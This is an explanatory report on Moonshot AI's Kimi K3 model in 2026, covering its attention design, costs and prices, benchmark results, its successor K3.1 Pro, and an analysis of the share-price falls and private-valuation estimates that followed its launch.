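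A table of fixed size cannot reproduce every detail of a long text, so K3 keeps DeepSeek's kind of attention in 24 of its 93 layers and uses the new kind in the other 69. The memory sizes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of the technical report and the code, imply that K3 needs about 27 gigabytes of attention memory for a million-token text, compared with about 105 if all 93 layers used DeepSeek's method. Below roughly 2,900 tokens, the new design needs more memory than the old one because the tables take up their full size from the start.

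Moonshot tested the method in a smaller model in October 2025, and other developers have since adopted it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from one of them, describes replacing a similar method from Alibaba's Qwen with Moonshot's. In test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the change raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

K3 also stores its weights in 4 bits, half the number V3 used for most of its multiplications. Moonshot AI trained the model with this format from the first stage of post-training so it could adapt to the lower precision.

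Reinforcement learning has grown much larger since R1, so R1's $294,000 figure doesn't indicate what this stage costs now. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of effort, and then trained a single model to match all nine. The agentic tasks run inside small virtual computers, and Moonshot created about 51 million of these during training and evaluation.

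Moonshot AI reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, this means that K2's design needs 2.5 times as much training computation as K3's to reach the same prediction error. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported this as an increase of 250 percent, which would be 3.5 times. Moonshot's figure combines the effects of architecture, data and training recipe, so it does not show how much each contributed. It also does not mean that K3 was cheaper to train than K2, since K3 activates more than three times as many weights.

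### From running cost to price

Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token it reads or writes, or 74 billion for DeepSeek V3 and 208 billion for K3, plus the operations for attention. The operator also has to pay for machines that hold the whole model in memory. Serving more users at once spreads that expense and lowers the cost per token, but each user waits longer, as SemiAnalysis found when it measured V3. The cost per token therefore depends on the speed of the service, even for the same model on the same chips.

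Prices also depend on the costs the seller has to recover and what customers are willing to pay. At launch, R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Kimi K3's launch price was much closer to those of its American rivals. The table gives Taboga's figures, including the cost of testing each model on the full Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

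| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the whole test suite | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

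K3's output price is 70 percent lower than Fable 5's and 50 percent lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the test suite on K3 cost only 57 and 29 percent less, respectively. K3 used about 130 million output tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models, which offset part of its price advantage. At $15 per million, those tokens account for about $1,950 of K3's $2,437 total cost.

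K3 was also the slowest of the six. The cheapest model in the table is an American one, Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's company xAI, which cost about a quarter as much to test as K3.

How K3 compares with other models on performance and cost depends on the task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at half the cost, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. On Moonshot's own coding test, K3 scored four points below Fable 5 at 38 percent of the cost. Moonshot launched K3 with only its most thorough reasoning setting. The lower settings should cost less per task, because Moonshot trained them by gradually reducing the number of tokens allowed per problem and penalising answers that exceeded the limit.

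Even the cost of running a test suite doesn't account for failures. If a user can tell when an attempt has failed and tries again, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. GLM-5.2 costs about 29 percent as much as K3 on the Artificial Analysis suite. If the same ratio holds on other tests, the savings depend on how often each model succeeds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Moonshot's published scores are 82.7 percent for GLM-5.2 and 88.3 percent for K3, so a success with GLM-5.2 would cost less than a third as much. On SWE-Marathon, which consists of very long programming jobs, the scores are 13 and 42 percent, so a success with GLM-5.2 would cost almost as much as one with K3. Repeated attempts at one task tend to fail for the same reason, so this calculation probably makes the weaker model look cheaper than it is.

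In long sessions, the price of input also depends on whether the host has kept its attention memory from the previous step. A coding assistant sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. Moonshot AI charges $0.30 per million tokens for this repeated input if it has kept the memory and $3.00 if it has not, and it reports that the lower price applies to more than 90 percent of input in coding work. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes a typical request as 400,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 4,000 new ones. The input for that request costs about 13 cents with the memory and $1.21 without it. For customers with this kind of work, how well the host manages its memory can matter more than the list price.

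### Why Chinese prices are low

Gordon lists several reasons why Chinese models tend to be cheap, including electricity, thin margins, frugal engineering and cheaper domestic chips. Some of these reasons matter much more than others.

Electricity costs less in China than in much of the United States, partly because the Chinese state has invested heavily in generation and transmission. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. An H100-class chip draws about 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 including its share of the server and cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 14 cents an hour, or 7 percent of the $2 hourly rent that DeepSeek assumed. Even free electricity would not explain a price 27 times lower than a competitor's. Cheap power has more effect on how quickly companies can build data centres than on the cost of running models.

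Thin profit margins also help explain the low prices of Chinese models. Gordon reports that Chinese developers accept them to win users and make their models a standard. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling access to R1 at cost. They also pointed out that Google's comparable reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was even cheaper, and that Google was unlikely to be selling at cost. This suggests that o1's price included a large margin, which OpenAI could charge while it had few competitors.

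A price is subsidized when someone other than the customer pays part of the cost. If DeepSeek sold R1 for what it cost to run, its owner High-Flyer, which financed the company itself, subsidized it by paying for the research. Gordon's account includes public investment in the power grid, which helps every user of electricity, but no state payments that lower the price of tokens.

DeepSeek's price probably covered the cost of running its model, because outside hosts matched it. About four months after R1's release, SemiAnalysis found that the cloud companies Lambda and Nebius were offering the model at the same price as DeepSeek while accepting texts more than two and a half times as long. Neither company is Chinese, and neither had an obvious reason to lose money on someone else's model. Hosts do not have to recover the cost of developing the model, and Ameya Karnitkar of the measurement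 company Larridin told Gordon that the only expenses that matter to them are "GPUs and energy". When anyone may host a model, competition pushes its price towards those expenses, whatever the developer would like to charge.

In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, about 17 times the $0.87 DeepSeek charged for V4. Both companies can buy Chinese electricity, and K3 activates only about twice as many weights per token as V4-Pro, so most of the difference must come from what each company chose to charge. Moonshot had a stronger model and too few chips to meet demand, so it had little reason to charge less. Its licence also requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it before hosting K3, which leaves K3 less exposed to price competition than R1.

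## What was different about Kimi K3 in July 2026?

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, surprised people because it was so good and came so soon. DeepSeek R1 had alarmed investors because it was cheap, but K3's prices were much closer to those of American models. Share prices fell the day after the launch, ten days before anyone outside Moonshot could download K3.

### What people expected in June

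Claude Fable 5 was the model Chinese developers had to match that summer. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Anthropic released it on 10 June as a restricted version of Mythos 5, which selected organisations had seen in April. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best American models.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 that month set off a public exchange about when China would have a model of Fable 5's class. Elon Musk replied to a post on the question with "Probably Q1", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, answered that it "won't take that long". Shen reports in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?* that Tang thought such a model could arrive before the end of 2026. Gordon writes that when K3 appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among those who thought a Chinese model close to the best American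 ones was still six months away, but does not quote him.

The forecasting group Sentinel had been less definite in April. Its forecasters' average date for an open model with Mythos-level abilities was 15 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would reach Fable's level by March 2027.

Musk's and Tang's forecasts were about a model that would match Fable 5, while the forecast that Gordon attributes to Amodei was about one that would come close. K3 came close five weeks after Fable 5's release, so Amodei's estimate was wrong by about half a year. It was less clear in July whether Musk was also wrong.

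### The launch

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters made it the largest open-weight model so far, nearly three times the size of Moonshot's K2 models. It accepts images as well as text. Its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, is one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words.

Moonshot AI designed K3 for long jobs with little supervision and described several in its launch post. K3 spent 48 hours designing a small chip to run a tiny language model, and the design worked in simulation. It also reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, a task that Moonshot says would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Moonshot chose these examples, so they show what K3 could do at its best but not how often it fails.

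Moonshot made more modest claims about K3's rank than some of the press did. It conceded that K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users would notice the difference. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the eight coding tests in Moonshot's table, but it beat Fable 5 on only three. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools, ten points below Fable 5. Gordon wrote that K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but Moonshot used that phrase only about a test of speeding up kernels.

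The models in the table weren't all tested under the same conditions. In several coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 in Moonshot's own harness, the software that gives a model its task and tools, while the rival models ran in others. This could have raised K3's scores, though on DeepSWE, the one test where Moonshot also reports a result from an outside harness, K3 scored 67.3 in that harness and 67.5 in Moonshot's. Fable 5 was also at a disadvantage, because the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer in its place when it refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy.

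Independent scores followed within a day. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, third behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). Grok 4.5 scored 54, and GLM-5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both scored 51. K3 was therefore one of several models close to the lead. According to Artificial Analysis, one or two labs at a time had led the index for most of the period since late 2022, but four more had come within ten points of the lead since early June.

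The same company's tests also showed where K3 was weaker. It answered 46 percent of factual questions correctly, up from 33 percent for its predecessor, K2.6. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51 percent of the time instead of declining, up from 39 percent. On a private test of long office projects, K3 came second to Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis found that it needed almost an hour per task, about two and a half times as long.

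K3's most publicised first place came from Arena, a company that asks people to compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gordon reported that an Arena benchmark ranked K3 as the best model available, which matches only the coding ranking.

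Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, nevertheless said that K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year" and that open Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones. Arena's results supported the second claim for front-end coding, but the index did not support it in general. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026) also quotes the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after R1.

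### The share falls of 17 July

Asian exchanges finished Friday trading before New York opened. Towfighi and Isidore report in *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* that Taiwan's main index closed down more than 6 percent. South Korea's market, which also has large chip companies, was closed for a holiday. Shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, fell 7 percent even though it had just reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. The table also gives Taboga's figures for the two days from Wednesday's close to Friday's.

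| Company or index | Friday 17 July | Wednesday's close to Friday's close | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | almost −30% | −35.1% | Gordon; Taboga |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% | Taboga |
| SoftBank | −9.0% | – | Gordon |
| TSMC | −7% | – | Gordon |
| Taiwan's main index | more than −6% | – | Towfighi and Isidore |
| Japanese market | −4% | – | Towfighi and Isidore |
| Nvidia | −1.2% at 2 p.m. | −4.6% | Gordon; Taboga |
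| Nasdaq 100 | −1.0% at 2 p.m. | −3.1% | Gordon; Taboga |
| S&P 500 | −1.3% after opening | −1.5% | Towfighi and Isidore; Taboga |

Nvidia's shares were down more than 3 percent early on Friday and had recovered over half of that loss by 2 p.m. in New York, but Nvidia still briefly lost its place as the world's most valuable company to Apple. Judging by the two figures for Z.ai, its shares had already fallen by seven or eight percent on Thursday. Investors had other bad news besides K3 that week. Chip shares had been sliding since late June, and American attacks on Iran were pushing up the oil price.

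The market reacted to K3 before Moonshot had released the weights, whereas R1's weights and technical paper had been public for a week before the market moved. Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July, and until then, as Axios pointed out, developers could not inspect the model or run it themselves. They could use it through Moonshot's app and API, which is how Arena and Artificial Analysis tested it so quickly. Investors therefore had some independent evidence on Friday that K3 was good.

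Traders knew much less about how K3 would affect prices. Moonshot might have missed its date or changed its mind, and nobody could tell what other companies would charge to host the model. The launch post gave K3's total size but not the number of weights active for each token, which largely determines the cost of running it. Traders probably moved faster than in January 2025 because they remembered R1. But American technology shares had recovered quickly from that episode, which was also a reason for caution.

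### The subscription pause and the release of the weights

By 20 July Moonshot had run so short of computing capacity that it paused new subscriptions. Taboga takes this as evidence that a model this good is not a complete product without the machines to serve it. The shortage does not seem to have put off Moonshot's investors. The company was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue in June, and the reported valuation had risen by October.

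Musk, who had earlier predicted when China would catch up, said he expected Grok 4.5 to outperform K3, though it was then three points behind K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, responded "Let's wait and see" on 21 July. Yicai's *China’s Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk’s Grok 4.5 Claim* describes his remarks as the company's first public comments since the launch.

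Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, its self-imposed deadline. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that it also released a technical report and three pieces of its internal software. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the software handles communication between chips in mixture-of-experts models, speeds up K3's new kind of attention and runs large numbers of AI agents. This was more than most developers publish, and it made K3 easier for others to serve.

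K3's licence was stricter than K2's. Moonshot had released K2 under the standard MIT text with one addition, the rule about displaying the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The separate agreement for large hosting companies was new with K3.

K3 soon lost its third place. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days, and by 6 August it led the index with 63 points, according to Artificial Analysis. Early tests of K3 in cybersecurity and mathematics, including one by a British government institute, put it much further behind the American models than its overall scores did.

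### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its API on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It did so that day (5 November in China). Moonshot made the new model by giving K3 more reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields and replacing some of its attention layers with sparser ones, which need less computation to process long texts. Metro Libre reports that the company also removed cybersecurity data from the training to limit misuse, and that it cut the price by a third.

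The table shows some of Moonshot's launch scores, as reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. All are percentages except GDPval-AA, which uses Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another.

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 57.9 |
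| SWE Marathon v1.1 | Very long programming jobs | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 45.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Professional office work | 1,846 | 1,866 | 1,573 | 1,754 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 70.0 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Hard academic questions | 51.1 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 40.0 |

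K3.1 Pro did best on tasks where it could search, run code and keep working for a long time. It depended on tools much more than Opus 5.5 did, since they raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 19 points and Opus 5.5's by 8. In scientific computing, it was far behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It scored 7.6 points higher than K3 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and about 4 points higher on Moonshot's own coding test, comparing only tests that kept the same name and version.

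K3.1 Pro looked weaker in real use than in Moonshot's table. Agent Arena, another of Arena's rankings, is based on users' working sessions instead of votes. It estimates how much better or worse than average each model does from signs of success or failure, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was 5.1 percent better than average, compared with 0.9 percent for K3. IT之家 led its report with K3.1 Pro's first place among open-weight models, but the model ranked 13th overall.

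In the October scores, K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.1, an updated version of the model Musk and Tang were arguing about, on most of the tests for which Moonshot lists both. By that standard, China had a model of Fable 5's class more than two months before the first quarter of 2027, so Tang was right. The question would remain open under a stricter standard that required the same knowledge without tools or the same skill in cybersecurity.

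### Why K3's index score fell from 57 to 44

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* now lists an index score of 44 for K3, down from 57 in July. The score fell because the company changed its index, which was on version 5 by late October, not because K3 got worse. A minor update in August had raised scores slightly.

The current version of the index averages nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each making up a quarter of the score. Several of the tests are harder than those developers were quoting in the summer. For example, K3 solved 88.3 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while its stronger successor solved 65.7 percent of those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the index now includes.

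The level of the score also depends on choices about scale. One of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts into a share of the maximum:

share = (Elo − 500) / 2,000.

The test makes up 15 percent of the index. Moonshot's table lists a rating of 1,678 for K3.1 Pro, which converts to a score of 0.589 and adds 8.8 points to the index. If the scale ended at 2,000 instead of 2,500, the same rating would add 11.8 points.

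The machine-learning writer Raschka therefore warns that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as well as the models. For example, K3's predecessor, K2.6, scored 44 in July, and K3 currently scores 44. Comparing those scores would wrongly suggest that Moonshot had made no progress between the two models, when K3 scored 13 points higher on the same tests.

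## Why did the two releases hit different companies, and did they cause the falls?

The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell by 1.5 percent around each release. Shares of chipmakers and their suppliers fell most in January 2025, while shares of Kimi K3's Chinese competitors fell most in July 2026. Investors seem to have learned different things from the two models. It is harder to establish how much of each fall the models caused, and the answer varies by company.

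### How news about a model changes a share price

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. The simplest valuation formula assumes that the cash a company earns for its owners grows at the same rate every year:

value = cash flow / (*r* − *g*)

Cash flow here means next year's amount, *r* is the yearly return investors demand for holding the share, and *g* is the growth rate. A company with a cash flow of $100, *r* at 9 percent and *g* at 6 percent is worth 100 / 0.03, or about $3,333. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5.4 percent after a new AI model is released, the value drops by about 17 percent to 100 / 0.036, or about $2,778, even though the company has lost no orders.

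These numbers are illustrative. They happen to reproduce Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025, but nobody knows what growth rates investors assumed, and Nvidia's actual growth was far from constant. But Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) pointed out that small changes to the growth and discount rates could easily take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value. In the example, cutting growth to 4.8 percent would take that much off a company worth $3.5 trillion, which was Nvidia's value on the Friday before the fall.

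Raising *r* from 9 to 9.6 percent has the same effect as cutting *g* to 5.4 percent. A war or a fear of higher interest rates can raise *r* for every company at once. Shares may therefore fall on the day of a model's release without anyone changing their mind about AI.

The formula may also help explain why some companies' shares react more than others. Investors value a young AI developer almost entirely for profits far in the future. With *g* at 7 percent instead of 6, the same cut of 0.6 points lowers the value by 23 percent. A large group with many businesses is much less sensitive. If its AI models account for a tenth of its value and that part loses 35 percent, the whole company loses 3.5 percent.

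### Which companies fell

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the two episodes using closing prices. For R1, he measured the change from Friday 24 to Monday 27 January 2025, because prices moved only after the news had spread. For K3, he measured it from Wednesday 15 to Friday 17 July 2026. The table shows some of his figures.

| Company or index | Around R1 | Around K3 |
|---|---|---|
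| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | −35.1% |

Taboga reads R1 as news about how much computing AI needs. Lower forecasts of chip sales meant lower valuations for companies throughout the supply chain. Companies that buy chips had less to fear. Axios reported that investors still expected Meta and Microsoft to spend record amounts on data centres, and now hoped the companies would get more out of each chip. Meta's shares closed that Thursday 6.1 percent above their level before the fall, after a good earnings report.

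K3 came with no such claim about costs. In Taboga's view, investors learned from it that there was one more credible supplier at an existing price. The companies with the most to lose were those selling nearly the same thing and little else. Before K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open models, but they have other businesses, such as shops, cloud services, games or phones, and their shares hardly fell.

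This account is persuasive about the Chinese companies but explains the contrast between the two years less well, because Z.ai and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025. R1 may have damaged their prospects just as badly, but they had no share price that could fall. The two windows also differ in length, with one day of trading in the first and two in the second.

The equal falls in the S&P 500 are partly a coincidence. Nvidia made up roughly 7 percent of the index in January 2025, so its fall took more than one percentage point off the index, while most other large companies were little affected. On 17 July 2026, the selling was broader and had spread to ten of the index's eleven sectors by late afternoon, Mint reported.

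Some investors also thought K3 was bad for chip demand, which makes Taboga's distinction less clear. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, said investors in Tokyo and Taipei had spent the day "pricing in doubt about whether AI capex will ever pay off". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes him alongside fund managers who drew the opposite conclusion. Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments expected infrastructure companies to remain the biggest winners, because China would need more computing power to deploy its own models. Stanley Tang of Sumitomo Mitsui DS Asset Management favoured memory makers because few companies supply memory chips, and he did not expect models like Kimi to reduce demand.

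The worry about R1 in January 2025 was that developers would need fewer chips to do the same work. Malek's argument reflects a different worry in July 2026, that they might not earn enough to pay for the chips they had ordered. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* reports a similar warning from Torsten Sløk of the investment firm Apollo. The big cloud companies were on course to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and he feared price competition from Chinese and open models could reduce the revenue meant to cover it. On this view, K3 threatened chipmakers indirectly, through their customers' profits, which could explain why Alphabet and Meta fell further than Nvidia this time. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thought the selling of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft was "misplaced" because he did not expect American companies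 and government agencies to adopt Chinese models to save money.

### What an event study can show

Share prices move every day for many reasons. Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a movement is unusual. They first use a quiet earlier period to measure how a share normally moves with the market. The usual summary is beta, the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent. The abnormal return is then the actual return minus the return that beta predicts:

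abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

The constant *α* is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and over a day or two it is close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia's beta was 2. With the S&P 500 down 1.5 percent, Nvidia would be expected to fall 3.0 percent. Its abnormal return around R1 was then −17.0 − (−3.0) = −14.0 percent. Around K3, the same calculation gives −4.6 − (−3.0) = −1.6 percent over two days, and Nvidia's shares often move that much for no identifiable reason. Nvidia also fell less than the semiconductor index in July, whereas in January it fell almost twice as far as the index.

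The adjustment is imperfect even for R1. Nvidia is part of the S&P 500, so subtracting the index's fall also subtracts some of the effect being measured. The abnormal return of −14 percent probably understates that effect slightly.

Economists then add up the abnormal returns over the event window and check whether the total is too large to be ordinary variation. They usually average over many companies so that chance events at individual companies cancel out. The method removes movements of the whole market, but it cannot separate the effect of a model's release from that of other news about the same companies in those days. Taboga reports raw price changes without subtracting normal returns, and he does not try to isolate the part that either model caused.

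The choice of event date also matters, and it is difficult for R1. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), who studied the abnormal returns of technology companies in the Nasdaq 100, used the launch date, 20 January 2025. That was also the day of President Trump's inauguration, and prices did not react to R1 until a week later. A window around the launch that is long enough to include the reaction therefore also includes the new government's first announcements.

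In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) asked which companies gained from R1. The study covers 3,474 American companies, excluding AI developers and their hardware suppliers. Zhao searched transcripts of the companies' earnings calls from 2023 and 2024 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and found 733 companies that had used them at least once. Zhao then measured abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January 2025, adjusting for the market and for differences between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

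The companies that had talked about generative AI did about 1.2 percentage points better than the rest. Zhao attributes this to the lower cost of using open weights and to companies being able to run them without sending confidential data to an outside provider. In support, Zhao finds a larger effect among small, young and cash-poor companies, and among those in research-intensive or highly competitive industries. The advantage had not reversed a month later. The effect was even larger in a similar analysis of Chinese companies.

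Zhao looked separately at the companies left out of the main sample. Seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, together with the makers of computers and electronic equipment, had an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent. The fall was larger among those that had discussed generative AI before R1.

Two checks make the main result more credible. Zhao found no difference between groups when companies were sorted by how often they mentioned tariffs instead of AI, and the groups sorted by AI mentions did not differ in the six trading days before R1. But the checks do not show why companies that mentioned AI more often did better after the release. Many of them sell software or business services. Investors who were leaving chip shares but wanted to stay in technology may have bought software shares, which would produce the same pattern even if they did not expect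 AI to become cheaper.

Zhao also applies the 1.2 percent to the 733 companies' combined worth of $16.7 trillion, which gives $200 billion of added value. The study measures a difference between groups, so this figure is correct only if R1 had no effect on the companies in the comparison group. It is still useful to set against Nvidia's loss of about $590 billion, because cheaper AI saves money for the companies that buy it, and the headlines about 27 January covered only the sellers.

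There is strong evidence that R1 caused the fall in suppliers' shares. The period Zhao studied includes Trump's announcement of Stargate, but that should have raised their shares. Chip and electricity companies also fell the most, as expected from the argument about computing needs. The main rival explanation is the tariff rumour described earlier, but it does not explain why power companies fell.

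### What else happened in July 2026

The causes of the July falls are much harder to separate, because chip shares were already falling before Moonshot launched K3. Mint reported that the Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 10 percent that week and ended more than 20 percent below its recent peak, the usual definition of a bear market. In Taboga's window, which covers Thursday and Friday, the index fell 5.8 percent, so it must have been at least 15 percent below its peak on Wednesday evening, before the launch.

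Several other things were pushing shares down:

- Netflix reported its weakest revenue growth in years, and its shares fell 7.3 percent on Friday.
- SpaceX lost 5.4 percent after calling off a test launch of its Starship rocket.
- The renewed war between the United States and Iran unsettled investors, and energy was the only sector of the S&P 500 to rise on Friday.
- Some investors were taking profits before the large technology companies reported their earnings. Others had been moving money into banks, industry and healthcare for a while.
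- The Next Web also lists worries about inflation and interest rates.

None of these explains why Z.ai lost a third of its value in two days. K3 is the obvious cause, because the fall was so large and K3 competes so directly with Z.ai. Z.ai's losses reached almost 40 percent by Monday's close, according to ChinaTechNews, even as Alibaba's shares rose on the preview of its new model, Qwen3.8 Max. For Nvidia, and even more for the S&P 500, K3 was one influence among many.

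The news may also have triggered selling that had little to do with AI models. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, told Mint that it had forced investors to unwind crowded positions quickly. Small investors had borrowed record amounts to buy technology shares and put record sums into options and funds that multiply daily gains and losses. When prices fall, lenders ask borrowers for more cash, and those who cannot pay have to sell, which lowers prices again. Modest bad news can then cause a large fall, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how important the news was. The same model might have moved prices much less in a calmer month.

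Taboga warns that K3 could have done more damage than the total fall shows, because good news in the same days, such as strong earnings from some companies, may have offset part of its effect.

### Did K3 cost OpenAI and Anthropic $314 billion?

The most widely repeated figure about K3 concerns companies that had no listed shares in July. On Monday 20 July the press reported that K3 had wiped $314 billion from the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic. The source was Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the online trading company IG, which runs a market where customers bet on what a private company will be worth at the end of its first day on the stock exchange. A day later Sycamore (2026), in *Kimi K3 shock*, raised the figure to $392 billion. He gave these values, in billions of dollars:

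| Company | Peak in June | Thursday 16 July | Tuesday 21 July | Change since Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2,220 | 1,789 | 1,557 | −13% |
| OpenAI | 1,750 | 1,322 | 1,163 | −12% |

Both estimates had dropped by about $430 billion from their June peaks before K3 came out, so the decline that Sycamore attributes to K3 continued an earlier and larger one.

Taboga's figures for the two companies are much smaller. He used futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, which also track the companies' expected value, and found falls of 1.8 percent for Anthropic and 5.0 percent for OpenAI. At IG's Thursday values, those falls total about $98 billion, less than a third of $314 billion. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since his window ends on Friday and IG's first figure runs to Monday. But the company that K3 hurt more also differs between the two markets.

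Both markets are small and thinly traded, so a handful of sales can move the price. A fall in that price doesn't show that investors in the two companies lost that much money. The same private company is also often valued differently in different markets. In April 2026, BeInCrypto's *Anthropic’s Pre-IPO Valuation Hits $1 Trillion on Jupiter* reported that Anthropic was valued at $1 trillion on one trading platform and $851 billion on another. Evalueserve's *Anthropic and the Mega-IPO March Set to Rewire Capital Flows* puts the values that professional investors accepted in the companies' latest large funding rounds at $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. On the eve of K3's release, IG's customers were valuing the companies 85 and 55 percent higher than that, respectively, so the prices reflected a good deal of optimism that could fade.

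Later prices show no sign of lasting damage. The trading platform Nasdaq Private Market valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $881 billion in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimi K3 Operator Moonshot Reportedly Files For Hong Kong IPO*. By October, the same outlet's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* put Anthropic at $1.32 trillion and OpenAI at $954 billion.

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 settled the bets that IG's customers had placed on its value. Its shares closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That was 2 percent below IG's estimate from before K3 and 12 percent above the one from 21 July. This does not prove that the July selling was a mistake, because Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in between and might have supported an even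 higher value without Chinese competition. But a few days' movement in such an estimate is weak evidence. On its first day of trading alone, Anthropic's value fell from $2.01 trillion at the opening to $1.75 trillion at the close, a larger drop than the $232 billion loss that Sycamore had linked to K3.

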